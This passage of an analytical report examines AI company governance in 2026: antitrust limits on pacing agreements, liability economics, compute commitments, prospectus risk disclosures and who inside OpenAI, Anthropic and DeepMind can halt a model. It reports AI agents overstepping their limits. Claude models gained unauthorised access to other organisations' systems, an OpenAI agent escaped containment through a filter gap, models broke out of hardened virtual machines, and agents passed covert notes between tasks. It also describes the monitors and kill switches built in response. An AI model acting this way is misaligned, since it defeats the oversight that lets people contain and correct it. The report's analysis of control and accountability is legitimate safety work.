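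In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

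The suit's claims are only allegations, and agreeing in public that an industry should slow down is different from agreeing to slow down. But the plaintiffs want triple damages, which shows executives how much a public discussion of pacing can cost them.

Officials offered little support for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and antitrust exemptions. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out supporting an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which would go further than the one in Amodei's essay.

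Their suspicion is reasonable. Two firms that would both profit by keeping prices high, but are each tempted to undercut the other, have the same payoffs as A and B. Competition law exists to stop them from reaching the outcome worth 3 to each, because customers would pay for it. An AI pause is different because it might prevent a disaster, but the companies hold most of the evidence about how likely that disaster is. If they were given an exemption without outside checks, the public would have to rely on the companies' own account of the risk.

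Some lawyers think antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than the debate implies. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says companies already have several ways to work together on safety with some legal protection. Miller and Felstead could both be right, because a joint pause restricts companies' output, while exchanging safety research does not. Several companies already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Just Security points out that SpaceXAI is not a member and that official advice on whether a joint plan is lawful often takes months. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every company to stop at the same thresholds, since companies would then be complying with the law rather than conspiring.

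### China

An agreement among American companies would still leave out their Chinese competitors. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules for it. This is what Armstrong and colleagues call a race with high enmity, in which some participants consider a rival's success almost as bad as a disaster.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves their interests. Brookings says that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence, and that China's best models are several months or more behind the American frontier. But the Chinese government could change its goals, and Chinese companies can try to match American models without a national plan.

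Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. This is a good answer to people who oppose testing requirements because of China, but not to those who object to a long slowdown by the United States alone, which would affect the race by far more than 2%.

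If American companies had an eight-month lead over Chinese companies and slowed to half speed to gain an extra year for safety work, they would take two years to make one year's worth of progress. If Chinese companies made two years' worth in that time, they would end up four months ahead.

Chinese companies might not keep up that pace, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. If Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters of their former speed, they would make 18 months' worth of progress in the two years, and the American lead would shrink to two months. Whether the United States can slow down alone and keep its lead therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. The less it relies on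 them, the more a long slowdown needs China's agreement.

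## How profit and investment affect the decision to hold back

A company with no rivals could still spend too little on safety, because most of the harm it might cause would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an external cost. For example, a factory that pollutes a river saves the price of a filter, while people downstream lose their fish. Rivalry, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, makes the problem worse.

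Courts can partly correct this by making the factory pay for the fish, as long as it has the money. Lawyers call a person or firm that can't pay what it owes "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) explains that somebody with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring a $100,000 liability exactly like one that would bring a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely. Its shareholders don't make up the difference, because limited liability means they can lose only what they have invested.

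### How much safety a company would buy

Suppose, for illustration, that spending x billion dollars on safety cuts the chance of a disaster to 0.10 × e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. With no spending the chance is 10%, and each extra billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

If the company spends x billion dollars on safety and can lose at most L billion dollars, its expected cost is x + 0.10 × e^(−x) × L. It minimizes this cost by spending until the last dollar spent on safety reduces its expected loss by one dollar, which happens when 0.10 × e^(−x) × L = 1, so x = ln(0.10 × L).

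A company that can lose 1,000 billion therefore spends ln(100), or about 4.6 billion, and leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost society 10,000 billion and the company had to bear all of that cost, it would spend ln(1,000), or about 6.9 billion, and leave a 0.01% chance.

| Most the company can lose ($bn) | Safety spending ($bn) | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm to society ($bn) |
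|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the company with 1,000 billion to lose spent the extra 2.3 billion, society's expected loss would fall by 9 billion but the company's own would fall by only 0.9 billion, so the company saves money by refusing. A company with 10 billion or less to lose spends nothing, which agrees with Shavell's general result that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

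The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires 6.9 billion of safety spending. The company with 1,000 billion to lose would still spend only 4.6 billion, because that plus an expected loss of 1 billion comes to 5.6 billion, which is less than the cost of complying. But a company with more than about 3,700 billion to lose would comply, even though the disaster would cost far more than it owns. Shavell finds that negligence has the same advantage in general. However, a court can apply a negligence rule only if it knows what proper care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

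The example leaves out a lot. Nobody knows how much risk a given sum removes, and money may achieve little if researchers don't know how to solve the problem. Executives who might die in a disaster have more to lose than their shares. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell treats care as non-monetary, and that the results change when care costs money. In this example, the company's best choice falls only from 4.605 to 4.602 billion, because money already spent on safety can't be lost again in a disaster.

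Unlike buying safety equipment, holding back a model costs a company mainly the revenue it gives up while it waits. How much that loss matters depends on what the company has already promised to pay.

The figure of 1,000 billion is at least realistic. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). In the example, a company with that much to lose spends about 5.0 billion, so a rising share price gives the owners more reason to be careful. It helps victims much less, because most of the $1.5 trillion consists of expected future profits, which would probably vanish after a disaster. Victims could more realistically hope for a share of the company's cash, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put at $131 billion before the share sale.

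### Contracts that fall due during a pause

AI companies reserve computing power years before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due by 2045.

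Other estimates of the total differ because people counted different contracts at different times. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, of up to $517 billion for agreements made in the 11 months to August. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the October filing to estimate at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or up to $750 billion including leased chips.

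Suppose Anthropic stopped releasing new models for 12 weeks, the length of the hypothetical review in the earlier backlog example. At $70.7 billion a year, it would owe about $16 billion in computing payments for that period. Its existing models would stay on sale, and they brought in $17.0 billion over the 13 weeks of the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So revenue would roughly cover the computing payments but not salaries and other costs, which the company has plenty of cash to pay.

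A pause long enough to stop revenue growing could leave Anthropic unable to make the payments it has committed to. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, while the payments due by the end of 2030 average more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its customers have committed to much less. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers leave with little or no notice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that a missed payment could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements and threaten its access to computing.

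Rosenbacke and colleagues write that this capital "bets on speed" and keeps the companies from slowing down. That seems about right for a pause of several years but too strong for one of a few months. The commitments are also somewhat flexible. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing came under short-term commitments, which cost more than multi-year ones, but the company could presumably let them lapse sooner. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent on serving customers. While holding back a model, it could use some of that capacity for safety research or sell it.

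### Shares and pay

A company about to sell shares has an added reason not to announce a long delay. Investors may offer less, leaving the company with less money for everything else, including safety. Anthropic's sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, had raised in June. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. OpenAI therefore has the most to lose from bad news in the months ahead.

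AI companies also pay many of their staff partly in shares. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 10%, and may be the person who has to recommend that delay. For this kind of reason, Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to hold no equity. But owning shares doesn't always keep employees silent. More than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed the July statement about pacing AI development, and shareholders also lose money if a disaster destroys the company.

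### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a prospectus describing the risks before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's describes them in 69,800 words. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says some of its own people share this concern. The company also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

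Investors in Anthropic also face a stated conflict between safety and revenue, since effective safety limits could reduce profits. Anthropic tells them that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. Mills reports that the company admits this could conflict with its safety practices, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

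Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. The prospectus briefly mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of skills that can follow. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which the company would have to name the people who supervise the AI and show that they can overrule it in practice. The objection fairly describes an external cost, but securities law was written to protect investors, and a prospectus can serve that purpose without covering harms to other people.

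Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He believes that Anthropic still won't slow down alone and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

The warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Companies can be sued for omitting a risk and lose almost nothing by including one, so they list everything. Commitments are more informative because investors can sue over those too, and Anthropic made no commitment to slow down alone.

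Anthropic has given up revenue over how customers use its models. It refused to let the US government use them for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The prospectus warns that the dispute could drive away other customers. Anthropic had a clear limit and kept to it, but refusing certain uses of a finished product is easier than leaving a better product unreleased.

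OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so its risk factors can't be compared. Its finances look more fragile. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from an audited statement that reached the press and that the Financial Times verified. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. A company losing that much depends on investors continuing to believe in its growth. Even so, OpenAI stopped all training and use of its main research model after the Hugging Face break-in, so heavy losses don't rule out a short halt.

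### Spending on the rules

A company that would save money by taking less care also has a reason to oppose laws that require more. In the safety example, if a rule forced the company with 1,000 billion at stake to spend 6.9 billion, its expected cost would rise from 5.6 to 7.0 billion. It would gain by spending up to 1.4 billion to block the rule, even though the rule would save society as a whole 6.7 billion on average. Amodei described the temptation in a January 2026 essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes his warning that AI is "such a glittering prize" that people will find it very difficult to restrain.

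Actual lobbying has cost much less. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on it in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and that Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Those sums cover lobbying on all issues, not just safety rules.

Election spending is larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a personal capacity. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both were initial sums, with most of the 2026 campaign still to come.

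Anthropic's donation is hard to explain by financial motives alone, since Anthropic also stands to earn more under looser rules. It may be acting on principle, but it could also gain from a law that makes rivals pay for precautions it already takes. The size of the donation doesn't help settle the question, because by the third quarter Anthropic took in $20 million in revenue in less than three hours.

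### Whether the incidents cost the companies anything

The pursuit of profit can also make companies more careful, and the incidents of 2026 were an early test of this. Customers may leave a company whose agents attack strangers, and insurers and lenders may demand precautions before they cover or fund it.

Anthropic had no obvious loss of customers after it disclosed its first three incidents in July. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, so the incidents might have done some damage. But Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on disappointing models and stronger competition, and says Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, whose incident was the most serious. If customers had been punishing poor safety, OpenAI should have suffered more.

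Investors seemed equally unworried. The prospectus disclosed that four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On 17 November Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company sold the shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50. The harm had been modest, so investors may have judged it correctly. A company whose agents did serious damage might fare much worse.

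Insurers have a stronger motive than customers to press AI firms to be careful, because they would pay for the damage. But Shavell argues that while insurers can easily charge less to a firm that installs a safety device, they struggle to reward good behaviour they can't observe, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. In that case, insurance can make a firm less careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that compulsory cover has the same weakness. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to assess one question about its research, and few insurers could do the same. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers could therefore do most about accidents of moderate size.

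Lenders and suppliers mainly want to be paid. The contract terms that Mills describes penalise missed payments, which pushes a company to grow. Anthropic's suppliers also kept signing contracts. After Anthropic had disclosed all four incidents, its commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the filings of 26 October and 2 November.

The law gives Anthropic more freedom than most companies have. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Special classes of shares also limit ordinary shareholders' power over its board. Directors would therefore have a good legal defence if they delayed a profitable model for safety. But the law leaves the balancing to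 them, so they could also defend releasing it. Chakravorti says Anthropic's public-benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results. After the incidents, the company investigated itself and opened its records to METR, both of which cost little compared with a long delay. Its share price suggests that investors don't expect its mission to cost them much.

Revenue pays for safety research, and a company needs frontier models to study how they fail. Anthropic could easily afford more of this work. The 2.3 billion that the company in the example refuses to spend is less than two weeks of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Higher revenue alone would not lead that company to spend it, because its best choice depends on how much it stands to lose, not how much it can afford.

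## Who can stop a model inside the company

AI companies had little market incentive to hold a model back in 2026, so the decision fell mostly to their own employees. The companies' published policies set out who those employees are and what powers they have, and OpenAI's policy is especially detailed.

### A release decision, step by step

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new model, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), the panel can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, what protections exist and how much risk remains. The panel then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

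OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision. The same leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the panel, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI also asks the panel to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The panel can review and object, but only the chief executive and the board, which may reverse the chief executive's decisions, can stop a model. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy or ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's advice, though access to very sensitive information is limited.

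Most of this oversight applies to a model's release. It covers a training run only if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk during development, and the company then picks a point in the run for a review.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, decisions were made by the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Most companies don't have a named officer with a defined job like this, but Kaplan also leads Anthropic's science, so he isn't independent in the way a bank's chief risk officer is supposed to be.

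Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies and doesn't say who sits on them. The lab belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board can overrule Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes that elect that board.

| Company | Who supplies evidence | Who may object | Who decides | Who can overrule | What is not public |
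|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its testing teams | The advisory panel; any employee | Chief executive or a delegate | The board and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Who approved a given release, and against what advice |
| Anthropic | Its testing teams | Staff, through internal channels | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | What directors and trustees said about it |
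| Google DeepMind | Its testing teams | Internal review councils | Internal governance bodies | Google's chief executive; Alphabet's board | Who sits on the deciding bodies |

Meta and SpaceXAI are simpler cases. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Both companies have published safety frameworks, but a director who tried to use one to stop a model over either man's objections could soon lose their board seat.

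Laws have pushed companies to write down who is responsible, but so far companies have mostly named corporate entities rather than people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European rules, makes one of its American companies responsible for compliance in the United States and gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of risk in Europe. It refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides on a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept this as an answer to their question about who can say no, because they want an identifiable person, a date, a number that somebody else can check, and a stop that the company has used or tested in front of an independent observer.

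### Boards, a trust and a foundation

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and its directors owed no duty to investors, which gave the board about as much formal independence as a board can have. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

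The board had the legal authority to act but still lost, because the staff sided with the chief executive and could make the company worthless by leaving. A law firm's review later concluded that the dispute was not about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of that company's directors. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release even where OpenAI's thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had not given the committee this power. It promises the committee "visibility into processes" and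 leaves reversals to the full board.

This gives people outside management real authority to stop a model. Its main weakness is that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board when the new structure began, so those directors were overseeing themselves. The committee has more protection than the 2023 board had because a state attorney general can enforce the terms, though the attorney general can't make engineers stay.

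Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no ordinary shares in the company but own a special class of stock that lets them elect directors, at first one and eventually a majority. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. This rule protects investors from an unreasonable trust, but it also means that if the trustees seriously threatened the company's value, the shareholders with the most to lose could join together to weaken them.

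The trust has no power over any particular model. To stop one, the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors, and the new directors would have to instruct or replace the chief executive. That could take months, so the trust is much better suited to changing what kind of company Anthropic is than to quickly halting a training run that has gone wrong.

A board risk committee could act sooner, because its members would follow the company's risks continuously. Few AI companies describe one. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% on this point in a December 2025 study by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management.

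### From a threshold to a decision

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how a good framework works. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and pairs it with a measurable standard of protection. If a model shows that sign, the company must meet the standard. If it can't, it should pause development or release until it can.

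Astra, a model that OpenAI released in 2026, is an example of how the chain works. Under OpenAI's two levels, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. The rating meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

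The test result led to safeguards within days, but OpenAI had not finished updating its rules. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document in mid-August, after that month's finding on Astra, and most of it dated from 2023.

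Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations and their reasons for each company on each criterion. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

| Area | Median score | Score for combining the best practices of all 12 |
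|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks them. The median score for having a risk officer was 0%, although appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.

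SaferAI scored the companies against a standard it had helped write, and judged whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company with excellent habits and a vague document would score badly. But vagueness matters now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, because a company that promised only to consider pausing can hardly break its promise. Even the maximum fine for a violation would be small for Anthropic, which took in more than $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

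Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Anthropic made a larger change soon afterwards, when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards.

In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It did not announce a halt to development, and the declaration did not delay the share sale, which went ahead later that month. In an essay that November, Amodei called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his principles voluntarily and hoped to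 formalise this over time.

### Safety cases

Under a framework, a company responds when a test reveals a danger, whereas a safety case requires it to show that the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments. A company can argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, and the third depends on judging a model's intentions, so companies increasingly rely on safeguards.

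Writing down a safety case lets someone notice when part of it turns out to be false. OpenAI's safety case for one training run in September 2026 assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September, an agent found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring detected the contact, but the assumption that the model could not reach the internet had failed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company giving this as its reason for stopping the run.

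However, a safety case is only as reliable as the people who check it for flaws. OpenAI wrote and accepted this one itself, then discovered a flaw when a model exploited it.

### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has stopped its own work several times, and these cases are the best evidence there is on whether internal control works. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 it took away staff access to its long-task model after the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its closed environment so it could publish some code. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let them resume one by one.

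The August pause was broader. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had committed in its framework to pausing at the Critical level. OpenAI used the time to seal off its research systems and extend its monitoring, though no law required it to. The monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use.

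In September OpenAI first stopped the run in which the agent had escaped. By the company's account, an alert came within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. On 25 September, five days after the escape, the company extended the stop to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it did so hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again.

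Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, describes what the company did during the pause. It built an offline copy of the world for models to train in and had its strongest models try to break out. They escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been separate. The company abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start afresh with more training against such behaviour, because the old run had already penalised escapes and the agent had escaped anyway.

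Nobody outside OpenAI knows who ordered these pauses. The August announcement uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the advisory panel nor the Foundation's committee. Under the framework, the decisions to pause and to resume belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. The condition for resuming in September was the company's own confidence, which no outsider could measure.

Since then OpenAI has made it easier to stop a model. Control Room, a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, went into service in November. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an earlier kill switch had failed in the September incident. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that a research job must request permission each time the model is to produce more output, and Control Room refuses the next request once someone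 marks the job as stopped. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores permissions it has already granted, and OpenAI hopes to eliminate this delay. Control Room covers all research on frontier models, while released products have separate arrangements.

Monitoring software can also pause a job when it rates the risk as high enough. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, and if monitors detect that one has reached the internet, they stop the work automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Staff then don't have to overcome their reluctance to interrupt an expensive run. An automatic stop would probably have made a difference in May and June, when staff saw forbidden internet traffic and let the tests continue. It is less useful against dangers that nobody has defined in advance, such as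 agents leaving one another notes on a service they are allowed to use.

Anthropic considered the same summer's events and decided differently. In August it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that it pointed to a 186-page risk report. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differ. But each judged its own models and safeguards, and no outside body could overrule either company.

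### Staff who object

Employees have an informal power to stop a company by refusing to work for it. They showed how strong that power is in 2023, but they have rarely used it for safety. When a single researcher resigns, the company can hire somebody less worried.

Resignations inform the public. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left in May 2024 and said the company had put products ahead of safety. That month the press revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. Other staff give warnings without leaving. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic when Jacob Coxon resigned, said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

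It reflects well on Anthropic that a safety lead can say this in public and keep the job. Hubinger's warning may also be worth more than a resignation, since someone who stays can still read the test results. But neither could stop a model. A company that tolerates dissent and carries on regardless has given its staff only the power to challenge its decisions.

Employees who object more quietly depend on legal protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred large frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to investigate. The company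 must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and brief its directors every quarter.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who came across an agents' message board while fixing a software service might have to rely on California's general law. It also doesn't cover posts on social media. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Anthropic's staff gained further protection when the company listed its shares, because American law shields employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. That might cover an employee who reported that the prospectus misdescribed the company's safeguards.

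Rosenbacke and colleagues want something like the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished. They propose that someone challenge each major decision before the company makes it, and that this person's pay and promotion not depend on the outcome. An independent supervisor would know the challenger's name, but the public wouldn't.

### What insiders know and whom they answer to

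The case for leaving control with insiders is that they know the systems best and can act soonest. In September 2026 a human reviewer at OpenAI had the alert 18 minutes after the escape, whereas outside reviews take weeks. An outsider with the authority to stop work but little understanding of the systems might halt harmless work, or let dangerous work continue because the paperwork looked right. The August pause is also good evidence that companies sometimes give something up for safety.

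In June, OpenAI's staff traced the alert quickly, but apparently nobody had the job of arguing for a stop.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, the launch director asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a real danger in a model, independently of one another. If any one of them can stop the model, the danger gets through only when all five miss it, about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If they can only advise a chief executive who overrules them half the time, the danger gets through about 52% of the time.

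But if each of the five reviewers has a veto and objects to one safe model in ten, together they will hold up 41% of safe models (1 − 0.9⁵). A company in a race won't tolerate that for long, and reviewers would soon learn to object less. The calculation also assumes that the five think independently, which is doubtful if the same executive appoints them all every year, as at OpenAI.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. Rost rated the voluntary commitments weakest in design, but included them because they govern the most capable systems in practice. The ratings are his alone, and he concedes that he can't tell whether weak design or powerful technology causes the trouble, because the two occur together in his sample. One of his tests of accountability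 is whether an independent body can impose consequences for poor conduct. Inside these companies, the Foundation's safety committee comes closest to meeting that test.

OpenAI could make its internal control more credible without slowing its engineers down. Before the next pause, it could state what evidence would end the pause, and then have the committee confirm publicly that this evidence had been found. Both steps would give someone other than the chief executive a reason to read the results before training resumed.

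## What outside evaluators and auditors can see and do

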